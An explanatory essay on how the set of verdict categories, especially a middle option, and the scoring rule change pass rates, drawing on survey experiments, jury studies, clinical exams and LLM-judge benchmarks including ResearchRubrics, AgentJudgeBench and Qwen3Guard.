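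Two features of the study probably make the problem look larger than it usually is. The researchers chose subjects that most people rarely think about, and they expect fewer hidden "don't knows" on familiar ones. The follow-up was also a closed question that listed "I don't really have an opinion" first. Kalton and Schuman report that people reading a list tend slightly to favor the first option, but that could hardly account for majorities this large.

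### Is the middle an easy way out?

People who lean one way might still choose the middle option. The best-known explanation, satisficing, comes from Jon Krosnick, who studies the psychology of survey answers. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, recall what they know, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. Tired or poorly motivated people may cut this effort short and settle for the middle, which is easy to choose and hard to call wrong.

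If satisficing explained most middle answers, offering a middle option should make the data worse by replacing real leanings with arbitrary neutral answers. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) tested this with an experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion in Europe. Respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements about science and technology, with or without a middle option. The researchers used a statistical model to separate random error from underlying attitudes. The middle option made answers more reliable by reducing random error, and it did not affect their validity, or how well they measured the attitudes in question.

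This result, from a paper Krosnick co-wrote, is hard to square with the idea that people choose the middle option mainly because it is easy. It fits better with the idea that people with no real leaning pick a side more or less arbitrarily when they have only two options, which adds noise. It doesn't rule out satisficing by a minority, because the benefit of letting neutral people say they are neutral could outweigh the harm from satisficing.

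A 2009 study by Neil Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas, described by Sturgis and colleagues, provides similar evidence. People first answered a question with three options, and those who chose the middle one then said whether they leaned to one side. Using these leanings did not significantly improve the validity of the answers, and the researchers concluded that people who had placed themselves in the middle belonged there. Sturgis and colleagues note that these people may still have been hiding the lack of an opinion, since the result shows only that they weren't hiding a leaning.

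Sturgis and colleagues give further evidence against satisficing. If people chose the middle option to save effort, those with little interest in a subject should choose it most. But among people with no opinion on the European Commission, 46% of those who had chosen the middle option said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who had said "don't know". The pattern was similar for GM food, and the difference for nanotechnology was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people with no opinion choose the middle option mainly to save face, since those who follow politics feel they ought to have a view.

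Other work is less favorable to middle options. Duane Alwin compared the reliability of large numbers of survey questions and found that those with three options were significantly less reliable than those with two, which he attributed to an ambiguous midpoint. Questions with five options were about as reliable as those with four, and those with seven were the least reliable. However, a 1980 review that Schwarz and Hippler cite rated seven-point scales among the best. The Eurobarometer experiment is the better test of the middle option because it varied only that option, while these comparisons mix questions on different subjects. But the experiment covered only one subject and only agree/disagree questions.

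### Numbers beside the labels

Many rubrics attach numbers to their categories. The choice of numbers can matter a great deal, as Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) showed in *Rating Scales*, but designers tend to treat it as a formality. In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone answered on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps ran from 0 to 10 for a random part of the sample and from −5 to 5 for the rest.

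On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% of people placed themselves on the middle step or below, compared with only 13% on the −5 to 5 ladder. With both ladders converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second. If passing had required a place above the middle step, changing the numbers would have cut failures by more than half.

People may dislike giving themselves a negative score. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues had 101 students rate either themselves or their parents in an anonymous questionnaire. The negative numbers raised both kinds of rating by similar amounts. In another experiment, 22 students read about someone who had rated his success in exams, and estimated how many he had failed. The estimate averaged 1.7 when he had marked −3 and 0.9 when he had marked 2 on the 0 to 10 scale, although both are the third step from the bottom.

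The researchers conclude that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but outright failure next to a −5, and fewer people recognize outright failure in their own lives. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994) reports the same effect for ratings of politicians. They got higher ratings on the scale with negative numbers both by mail and by telephone, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the scale.

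A rubric scored from −2 to 2 could differ in the same way from one scored from 1 to 5, even with identical labels. "Poor" might mean "little of value" next to a 1 and "harmful" next to a −2. If LLM judges read the labels as people do, which only experiments on them can show, they would use the bottom category less often on the −2 to 2 scale and the pass rate would rise.

### From opinions to graded work

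These surveys differ from an evaluation mainly because they measure attitudes, which have no correct answer. When adding a middle option changes the answers of 15% of people, nobody can say whether the old or the new percentages are right. But an evaluator with an intended standard can have experts grade a sample of the work to find out which set of categories comes closer to that standard.

However, the options can influence the response even when a question has a correct answer. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on family income. In one version, people were asked whether the income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said no. In another, the questions started at $25,000 and worked down until they said yes. In the first version, 37.5% of people reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second.

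Schwarz and Hippler report a similar result for television. When the list of options started at "up to half an hour" a day, 16% of people said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when it started at "up to two and a half hours". Few people can remember how much they watch, so they estimate, and they take the middle of the list as typical. An LLM judge doesn't need to rely on memory because the work is in its prompt. But when a criterion is vague, such as "adequate depth", the judge still has to decide how much depth is adequate, and the list of verdicts may be one of the few clues it has.

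Some of these effects come from human motives that have no obvious counterpart in a model. An LLM judge that grades each answer in a separate call doesn't get tired as it grades more answers, and it has no interviewer to impress. It might still reproduce the resulting habits because it learned from text by people who have them, but these surveys can't establish that. The effects that depend on wording are more likely to carry over. "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is true of a person with no opinion, whatever their motives, and an ambiguous verdict will be true of two kinds of answer whoever the judge is. Evaluators can also use the follow-up question to ask a judge why it chose the middle verdict, though the explanation may not reflect what produced the choice.

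Survey percentages also combine answers from hundreds of people who interpret the options slightly differently, so individual quirks partly cancel out. Most evaluations use one judge for every item. If that judge applies "partly satisfied" more generously than the designer intended, it may do so throughout the run, and grading more items will not correct the bias.

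## Experiments with human juries and examiners

Jurors and examiners resemble LLM judges more than survey respondents do, because they apply a set standard to each case. Their verdicts also affect whether a defendant goes to prison or a medical student has to retake an exam. But most jury experiments use mock jurors, who know that their answers won't affect a real defendant. As in a split ballot, researchers can give randomly assigned groups the same case with different sets of verdicts to choose from. In the comparisons below, an acquittal corresponds to a pass.

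### Adding a lesser charge

In 1970, a Michigan jury acquitted Ronald August, a white police officer who had shot a young Black man, Auburey Pollard, at the Algiers Motel during the Detroit riots of 1967. The judge had allowed only two verdicts, innocent and guilty of first-degree murder. Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, report that many lawyers thought the jury acquitted August because it could not choose second-degree murder or manslaughter.

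The psychologist Neil Vidmar tested this idea in an experiment published in 1972. He gave mock jurors a similar shooting case with ambiguous evidence and varied the set of verdicts they could choose from. Kaplan and Simon report the acquittal rates for two of these sets, and *Improving Jury Deliberations* (1983), a law review article, gives the full results for the larger set.

| Verdict | Two options | Four options |
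|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 54% | 8% |
| Manslaughter | not offered | 21% |
| Second-degree murder | not offered | 63% |
| First-degree murder | 46% | 8% |

84% of the jurors chose one of the two lesser charges. These options reduced acquittals by 46 percentage points and first-degree convictions by 38, more than four fifths of each. The losses are nearly proportional, like those in many of the opinion surveys. But both new verdicts were convictions, so the acquittal rate fell to 8%. If the law had treated them as acquittals, the same answers would have given an acquittal rate of 92%, although jurors would presumably have chosen differently.

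A lesser charge takes votes from both acquittal and conviction on the main charge, so either side in a trial may want one. According to *Improving Jury Deliberations*, the option developed to help prosecutors get a conviction when they could not prove every part of the main charge. Defendants later began to request it too, hoping the jury would be merciful.

Kaplan and Simon tested whether Vidmar's result held for another crime and for different strengths of evidence. They gave 307 white students a story about a driver who had killed someone, along with one of four sets of possible verdicts. The students saw the sentence for each verdict but not its legal definition. The researchers also varied the strength of the evidence and the victim's race. The table combines all levels of evidence and gives the acquittal rate first for a Black victim and then for a white one.

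| Guilty verdicts available | Sentence | Chose "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 25 years to life | 75.6% and 76.4% |
| Second-degree murder | 5 to 20 years | 56.2% and 61.2% |
| Manslaughter | 1 to 5 years | 45.2% and 54.5% |
| All three | As above | 42.5% and 44.7% |

The first three sets all have two options, so the number of options can't explain the differences between them. Students acquitted more often when the only guilty verdict was more severe. But the name of the crime changed along with the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

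Adding both murder charges to the manslaughter set did not significantly change the acquittal rate. Students who wanted to convict already had a mild verdict available, and few of them chose a harsher one. If people lean toward giving each label an equal share, as in partition dependence, increasing the guilty labels from one to three should have reduced acquittals. With the weights used earlier to illustrate that effect, the reduction would be 7.5 points. The acquittal rate fell slightly, but the groups were too small to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

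The strength of the evidence mattered too. When it was weak, about 94% of students acquitted the driver, and the available verdicts made no significant difference. In the strong-evidence version, the driver was drunk, had a bad record and had run a red light. None of the 18 students whose only guilty option was manslaughter acquitted him, but 9 of the 21 whose only guilty option was first-degree murder did. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since students could believe the driver had done something seriously wrong without thinking it was first-degree murder.

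An LLM judge could face the same problem when an answer has a real but modest error and the rubric offers only "acceptable" and "completely unacceptable". The judge might pass the answer because the failing verdict is too harsh. Adding a milder failing category, such as "needs correction", could lower the pass rate.

### Better fit or a change in preference?

Jurors with fixed preferences could produce all of these results. A juror who thinks second-degree murder is the right verdict chooses it when it is available and settles for another verdict when it is not. Under this explanation, adding options can reduce the share of an existing verdict but never increase it. In the experiments by Vidmar and by Kaplan and Simon, adding lesser charges to a choice between acquittal and first-degree conviction did not increase either verdict.

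There is also evidence that the available options can change how people judge a verdict. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) tested the classical assumption that the ranking of two options should not depend on which others are present. Its five experiments on legal decisions showed systematic violations, including the compromise effect, the tendency to favor an option in the middle of the set.

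A verdict's middle position only partly explains its appeal, though. Second-degree murder and manslaughter were both middle options in Kaplan and Simon's four-verdict set, but manslaughter received 42–52% of the choices and second-degree murder only 7–11%. In Vidmar's shooting case, second-degree murder was more popular than manslaughter. The facts of the case evidently influenced which middle verdict people preferred.

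### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

For centuries, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven. The last two were acquittals with the same legal effect. *The Case Against ‘Not Proven’* (2022) explains that many people saw "not proven" as an intermediate verdict that let a jury signal that it believed the accused was guilty but that the evidence fell short of the required standard.

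The largest experiment on the not proven verdict is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. In 2018, researchers recruited 863 jurors, broadly representative of the Scottish population, for 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a video of about an hour of a rape or assault trial, then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries could choose only guilty or not guilty, and the other half could also choose not proven. The researchers also varied jury size (12 or 15) and whether the jury needed a simple majority or a unanimous decision. Jurors recorded their own preferred verdict before and after the discussion.

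| Jurors' preferred verdict | Two verdicts, before | Three verdicts, before | Two verdicts, after | Three verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 38% | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Not guilty | 62% | 23% | 69% | 14% |
| Not proven | not offered | 50% | not offered | 65% |

Before deliberation, the share of jurors favoring "not guilty" was 39 percentage points lower in the group with three verdicts than in the group with two, and the share favoring "guilty" was 10 points lower. About four fifths of the support for "not proven" therefore came from jurors who would have acquitted anyway. The other fifth came from jurors who would otherwise have favored "guilty", which raised the total share favoring an acquittal.

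Both "not proven" and a lesser charge give jurors a middle verdict, but "not proven" raised acquittals because it legally counts as one and some jurors chose it instead of "guilty". The lesser charge lowered acquittals because some jurors who would have voted "not guilty" convicted of manslaughter instead. In a rubric, the equivalent of "not proven" would be a weak passing verdict such as "no serious error found". A judge with doubts about an answer might choose it instead of failing the answer, which would raise the pass rate.

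The jurors' explanations suggest that adding "not proven" also changed what "not guilty" meant to them. Those who chose "not proven" tended to say that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is also enough for a "not guilty" verdict. Those who chose "not guilty" when both were available tended to say that the accused was innocent or that a witness had not been truthful. The law defined "not proven" only as an acquittal, and some jurors wrongly believed that the accused could be tried again after it. Evaluators who add a verdict to a rubric should therefore check whether the judge still interprets the existing ones the same way.

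The effect on whole juries is much less certain. Four of the 32 juries offered three verdicts convicted, compared with three of the 32 offered two, and the Scottish Government cautions that so few juries could have revealed only a very large difference. Of the 26 three-verdict juries that acquitted, 24 chose "not proven". In real Scottish courts in 2017–18, only 17% of acquittals were "not proven", although the figure was 35% for rape and attempted rape. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence in both trials finely balanced, which probably explains much of the gap. When they analyzed the two trials separately, support for "guilty" after deliberation differed significantly between two-verdict and three-verdict jurors only in the assault trial.

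Other features of the jury mattered too. After deliberation, 3% of jurors favored "guilty" on 12-person juries that had three verdicts and needed to be unanimous, compared with 37% on 15-person juries that had two verdicts and needed a simple majority. An evaluator who combines the votes of several LLM judges would also need to keep the voting rule fixed when testing a new category.

In an earlier study, *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007) concluded that "not proven" mostly replaces outright acquittals and rejected the common view that it draws jurors away from convicting. According to the Scottish Government's *Previous research on not proven*, they had 104 mock jurors give verdicts with one set of options and then again with the other. This design shows how each person's verdict changed, though people may try to be consistent with their first answer. The Scottish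 study, with a much larger sample, also found that most "not proven" votes replace acquittals, but it found that enough of them replace convictions to matter.

Later evidence also suggests that the verdict reduces convictions. In a letter to the Scottish Parliament, the Scottish Government (2024) quotes research by Jackson and colleagues that found lower conviction rates with three verdicts than with two, across offenses including physical assault, rape and homicide.

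Smithson and colleagues also asked jurors how likely it was that the accused was guilty. Those who chose "not proven" gave middling probabilities, while those who convicted on a lesser charge gave markedly higher ones. Jurors who chose the two middle verdicts therefore held different beliefs about the case and were not all just unsure. Those who chose "not proven" also found it harder to decide than those who chose any other verdict, but the researchers found no direct evidence that they used it to avoid a decision.

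Scotland has since abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* became law on October 30, 2025, and the verdict is unavailable in new criminal trials from January 1, 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025). Juries now choose between guilty and not guilty. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the old verdicts remain only for trials already under way on that date, which for a jury trial means the court had read the charges to the jury.

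On the same day, the majority needed for a conviction rose from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. Removing "not proven" should make convictions more likely, if the mock juries are a good guide, while the larger majority should make them less likely. A simple comparison of conviction rates before and after 2026 therefore won't show the effect of removing the verdict.

### The "borderline" grade in clinical exams

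A middle category can also affect the pass rate even when it counts as neither a pass nor a fail. Medical schools often test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between timed stations and perform a task at each, such as examining a patient's chest. The examiner scores the performance on a checklist and separately gives an overall rating, which might be "clear fail", "borderline", "clear pass" or "excellent". The school uses the "borderline" ratings to set the checklist score needed to pass.

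In the borderline-group method, the pass mark is the average checklist score of the candidates whom examiners rated as borderline. In the borderline-regression method, the school fits a straight line to the checklist scores and overall ratings of all the candidates, and the pass mark is the score that the line predicts for a borderline rating. Suppose 100 candidates take a station with these results:

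| Overall rating | Value | Candidates | Average checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fail | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| Borderline | 2 | 20 | 55% |
| Clear pass | 3 | 50 | 75% |
| Excellent | 4 | 20 | 90% |

The borderline-group method gives a pass mark of 55%. For the regression method, the best-fitting line is:

checklist score = 22.24 + 17.24 × rating

A borderline rating counts as 2, so the pass mark is 56.7%. With either method, a borderline candidate passes or fails on the checklist score. If the borderline group's scores are spread evenly around their average, about half the group passes under the first method.

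The pass mark still depends on how examiners use the category. Suppose they are reluctant to fail anyone and move five "clear fail" candidates, who averaged 40%, up to "borderline". The borderline group's average score, and therefore the pass mark, falls to 52%. A candidate who scored 53% now passes, although nobody's performance has changed. The regression method is less sensitive because it uses every candidate's score, but its pass mark also falls, from 56.7% to 54.8%.

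When an LLM judge checks a long report against many criteria, evaluators of AI systems could use either method to decide how many the report must meet. Experts would give a sample of reports an overall rating, and the reports they rated as borderline would set the threshold. If the LLM judge gave the overall ratings instead, its leniency could lower the threshold in the same way as the reluctant examiners' leniency.

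## The same verdicts scored under different pass rules

The jury experiments changed the verdicts that people could choose from. Other research isolates the effect of scoring by keeping an LLM judge's verdicts and changing only the pass rule, which can move a score by from a few points to more than 40 points. Researchers have also used re-scoring to argue both for giving judges two verdicts and for giving them three.

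### Half credit and the strict rule

Sharma and colleagues tested three AI research agents, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI and Perplexity, on the 101 prompts of the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark. Each prompt asks for a research report and comes with 20 to 43 human-written criteria, 2,593 in total. LLM judges marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The researchers then scored the verdicts once with half credit for "partially satisfied" and once with the strict rule.

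| Agent | Strict rule | Half credit | Lenient rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 61.5% | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| OpenAI | 59.7% | 66.4% | 73.1% |
| Perplexity | 48.7% | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The paper gives the first two columns. The third follows from them, because half credit always falls midway between the strict and lenient scores when the verdicts stay the same.

The agents stay in the same order under all three rules, but Gemini's lead over Perplexity shrinks from 12.8 points under the strict rule to 11.1 with half credit and 9.4 under the lenient rule. Perplexity, the weakest agent, gains the most from half credit (7.9 points, compared with 6.7 for OpenAI and 6.2 for Gemini) because it has the most points missing under the strict rule. The share of unsuccessful work that was half finished is similar for each agent, with the lenient rule recovering between 31% and 33% of the missing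 points.

The choice of rule also affects the paper's main conclusions. Sharma and colleagues emphasize that no system exceeds 70% compliance with the rubrics. That is true with half credit and under the strict rule, but Gemini and OpenAI would both exceed 70% under the lenient rule. The paper's analysis of which kinds of criteria the agents fail uses something close to the lenient rule, because it counts only "not satisfied" as a failure. A partly met criterion therefore loses half its credit in the main score but doesn't appear among the failures.

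The strict rule has a less obvious problem with criteria that describe faults. Each criterion in *ResearchRubrics* has a weight from −5 to 5, and negative weights belong to faults such as factual errors or irrelevant material. The score for a report is:

score = sum of (weight × verdict value) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a fault has a weight of −4, the positive weights add up to 100, and the judge finds the fault "partially satisfied", meaning that the report partly commits it. With half credit, the report loses 2 points. The strict rule, as the paper describes it, converts every "partially satisfied" to "not satisfied", so the report loses nothing. This makes the rule strict about requirements but lenient about faults. To be strict about both, a rule would have to count "partially satisfied" as 0 for a requirement and 1 for a fault.

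The judges' prompt also included the criterion's weight and required each label to be returned with its usual score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The strict scores therefore come from verdicts given under instructions that included half credit.

### Does merging two verdicts improve agreement?

Sharma and colleagues prefer two verdicts to three because the judges then agree better with people. They compared the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 303 reports with the correct verdicts, which nine experts supplied. Agreement, measured by macro F1, averaged about 0.55 with three verdicts and 0.73 after the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good work from bad.

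F1 combines precision and recall for each verdict. Precision is the share of the judge's uses of the verdict that match the experts, and recall is the share of the experts' uses that the judge matches. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 across verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

The merged score uses the same judge and expert verdicts as the original score. An invented example with 100 criteria shows how merging can produce an increase of this size.

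| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 46 | 9 | 5 |
| Experts: partially satisfied | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Experts: not satisfied | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The judge and the experts agree on 65 criteria. F1 is 0.79 for "satisfied", 0.59 for "not satisfied" and 0.24 for the middle verdict, which gives a macro F1 of 0.54. Merging the middle verdict into "not satisfied" turns the 11 disagreements between those two verdicts into agreements and removes the lowest F1 from the average. Without any improvement in the judge, agreement rises to 76 criteria and macro F1 to 0.75.

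Merging "partially satisfied" into "satisfied" instead also raises agreement, to 79 criteria, and macro F1, to 0.72. Merging categories can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the simple agreement rate cannot fall. Merging all three verdicts into one would produce perfect agreement.

The two scores also have different baselines. When all verdicts are equally common, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.5 with two. The judges in *ResearchRubrics* covered about 32% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score with three verdicts and 46% with two. The two-verdict result is still higher after this correction, but the correction is rough because the real verdicts are unlikely to be equally common.

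Some of the ambiguity may come from the wording of the judges' prompt. "Not satisfied" means that key elements are missing, incorrect or inadequately addressed, and "partially satisfied" means that the report is incomplete or lacks important aspects. A report that omits one important element fits both definitions, so a judge and an expert could both follow the instructions and still disagree.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the wording of the criteria and had the judge grade the reports again. Adding short examples raised macro F1 from 0.52–0.54 to 0.56–0.57 with three verdicts, and from 0.70–0.73 to 0.72–0.76 with two. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it to 0.37–0.42 with three verdicts and 0.51–0.56 with two. The expansion therefore lowered agreement by about as much as merging the verdicts had appeared to raise it, but here the judge's decisions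 themselves had changed.

A third verdict category doesn't always reduce agreement by much. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix problems in 58 design proposals for open-source software, using 1,726 criteria based on human reviewers' comments on the same proposals. Three LLM judges each grade every criterion three times, which gives nine verdicts per criterion. An agent's suggestions can satisfy a criterion, fail to address it, or contradict it, so the extra category divides the failures.

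| Agreement among the nine verdicts | Failing verdicts merged | Failing verdicts separate |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between pairs | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| All nine verdicts the same | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Separating the two kinds of failure lowers average agreement by less than two points. One likely reason is that a judge can check for "contradicted" by looking for a statement that conflicts with the reviewers' decision. "Partially satisfied" is a matter of degree, and the judge has no similar test for how much of a requirement is enough.

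The comparison with *ResearchRubrics* is loose, though, because *SLR-Eval* measures here whether judges agree with one another, and rare verdicts have little influence on its statistics. Contradictions are rare, and even the agent that produced the most had about two per task, out of about 30 criteria. With so few contradictions, the 4.3-point drop in unanimous verdicts suggests that judges disagreed fairly often about what counts as one.

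*SLR-Eval* gives 1 for a satisfied criterion, 0 for an unaddressed one and −1 for a contradicted one, so that an agent can't gain by submitting as many guesses as possible. Grok 4.6 at its high reasoning setting scores 0.223 under this rule, but would score 0.304 if contradictions counted as 0. The penalty for wrong guesses also accounts for much of the apparent harm from extra reasoning. Three models, including Grok, scored slightly lower when they reasoned for longer. When the same verdicts are scored without the penalty, Grok's decline is half as large and the other two models show none.

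### A merge that uses the correct answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses re-scoring to defend the middle verdict. The benchmark tests judges on AI systems' plans for using software tools. A system receives a request and a list of tools, then writes the sequence of tool calls it would make. The judge scores the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four qualities: whether it chooses the right tools, names the right inputs, orders the calls sensibly and covers the whole request.

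Each of the 3,808 tasks has a known correct sequence, so a program can score the same four qualities. For inputs, for example, a call scores 1 if it has exactly the expected input names, 0.5 if it has all of them plus some extras, and 0 if any are missing. The program then averages over the calls, so its score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Agreement between the judge and the program on one verdict is:

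agreement = 1 − |program's score − judge's verdict|

If the program gives a 1, a judge that gives 0.5 earns half a point of agreement. This score measures how well the judge matches the program, not how many plans pass, so a judge could score well even when nearly all the plans fail.

The researchers compared this three-level scoring with a two-level version. They changed each 0.5 verdict to a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to a 1 otherwise. The table shows the results for six judges that could see the correct sequence.

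| Judge | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Agreement, three levels | Agreement, two levels | Gain in points | Half the share of 0.5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 7.9 | 7.0 |
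| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% | 8.3 | 6.1 |

Going from three levels to two reorders the judges almost completely. QwQ-32B falls from first to a tie for fourth, while GPT-OSS-20B rises from fifth to first. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Verma and colleagues conclude that the middle verdict provides information that is lost on a two-level scale, and they recommend keeping three levels.

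The researchers point out a simpler cause for the reordering. Their conversion uses the program's score to determine what a 0.5 becomes, so every 0.5 counts as correct. A judge that answered 0.5 every time would get 100%. When the program's score is 0 or 1, a 0.5 verdict is worth half a point with three levels and a full point after the conversion. A judge should therefore gain about half a point for every 0.5 verdict it gave. The last two columns of the table show that four of the six judges gained within one point of that amount.

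A pass rule cannot work this way, because it has to treat every 0.5 the same, whatever the right answer is. This undermines one of the paper's practical recommendations, that people who need a simple pass or fail should prefer GPT-OSS-20B to QwQ-32B. In a real evaluation, they would have to count all of GPT-OSS-20B's 0.5 verdicts as passes or all as fails, and the experiment didn't test either rule.

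The experiment also can't show that a 0.5 verdict leans toward the right answer, because the program set the direction of the lean. Verma and colleagues say that a judge's use of 0.5 is systematically related to its capability, but the two judges that used it most were GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the six, and GPT-5.4, one of the most advanced.

The results are weak evidence that judges use 0.5 for harder cases. After the conversion, only verdicts of 0 and 1 can be wrong. About 4% of these were wrong for GPT-OSS-20B and 5% for GPT-5.4, compared with 6% for QwQ-32B and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used 0.5 least. The first two judges would be expected to have lower error rates if they gave difficult plans 0.5. But the judges also differ in ability, and six judges are too few to separate the two explanations.

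### How the rule changes the gap between judges

The comparisons of individual judges in *AgentJudgeBench* are better evidence about pass rates. Verma and colleagues cross-tabulated the verdicts of the pair of judges that agreed most and the pair that agreed least. At least one judge gave a 0.5 in about 95% of the first pair's disagreements and 97% of the second's, so the judges hardly ever gave a 0 and a 1 to the same work.

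Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed less than any other pair. The row and column totals of their table give the pass rate each judge would report for the same plans, with each of the four qualities counted as a separate item.

| Pass rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 78.9% | 68.5% | 10.4 |
| Half credit | 88.9% | 82.7% | 6.2 |
| Lenient rule | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.0 |

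Switching judges would change the pass rate by about ten points under the strict rule and by two under the lenient rule. The two judges mostly disagree about whether a plan deserves a 1 or a 0.5, and they give few zeros. The prompt instructs judges to prefer a 1 unless they find a clear violation. Changing the pass rule would shift the pass rate by up to 20 points for Claude and 28 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of rule affects the pass rate more than the choice of judge.

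The two judges agree most often under the lenient rule, largely because both pass nearly everything. They gave the same verdict in about 70% of cases with three levels, 73% if 0.5 counts as a fail, and 97% if it counts as a pass. Under the lenient rule, they would agree almost as often if each had chosen its few failures at random. Their high agreement is therefore a weak reason to choose that rule, which produces a stable pass rate but does little to identify good plans.

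### Choosing a rule for each benchmark

The same choice arises with safety classifiers. A guard model is a language model that checks prompts and responses for harmful content, usually labeling each as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application's policy. Users can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which corresponds to choosing the strict or lenient rule.

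The team created the label in a way that resembles the two cut points of the threshold model. Their training data initially had only safe and unsafe labels. They trained two versions of the classifier on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, which made one stricter than the other, and then used both to label data that neither had trained on. They labeled an item "controversial" when the two versions disagreed, so the middle category contains what a strict classifier would flag and a loose one would allow.

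The table compares the F1 scores of PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard for detecting harmful English prompts. PolyGuard was the best of the earlier guard models in the report's tests on these prompts.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict mode | Qwen3Guard, loose mode | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
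| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The report gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0 on English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard. According to a note to its table, this average uses the better-scoring mode on each benchmark. It takes the loose score for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and the strict score for the rest. Using one mode throughout gives about 86, below PolyGuard's average. Qwen3Guard's lead therefore depends on choosing the pass rule for each benchmark after seeing the results.

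The Qwen Team attributes the differences to the benchmarks' policies. Aegis labels borderline prompts as harmful more readily than OpenAI Moderation does, so no single mode suits both. The F1 scores support this explanation and also limit how much of the "controversial" category can be harmful. When a classifier flags an additional group of prompts, its F1 moves toward twice the share of that group that the benchmark labels harmful. On ToxicChat, flagging the controversial prompts lowers F1 from 82.8 to 68.9, so fewer than 34.5% of them can be labeled harmful. On Aegis, flagging them raises F1 from 76.0 to 91.4, so more than 45.7% must be labeled harmful.

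The same label can therefore let many prompts wrongly pass under one standard and few under another. In loose mode, all controversial prompts pass, but by the Aegis labels, nearly half or more of them should have failed.

The modes differ most on RTP-LX, a collection of prompts in many languages. For Arabic prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. Across 30 less common languages, the averages are 83.9 and 43.9. A company that chose loose mode because it worked well on ToxicChat would miss a large share of the prompts labeled harmful in RTP-LX.

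The mode matters much less when Qwen3Guard classifies responses. On seven sets of English responses, it averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the best earlier model's 79.9. The team suggests that the benchmarks disagree more about prompts because some are designed on the assumption that a model will answer a risky prompt safely, while others are designed for blocking the prompt in advance.

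The team also tested what the third label contributes by training a 4-billion-parameter version without it. On the seven sets of English prompts, this two-label version averages 85.8. The version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, and reaches 89.4 only when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark. On prompts, then, the label helps by letting the user move the boundary. On responses, strict mode averages slightly higher than the two-label version, at 83.1 compared with 82.2.

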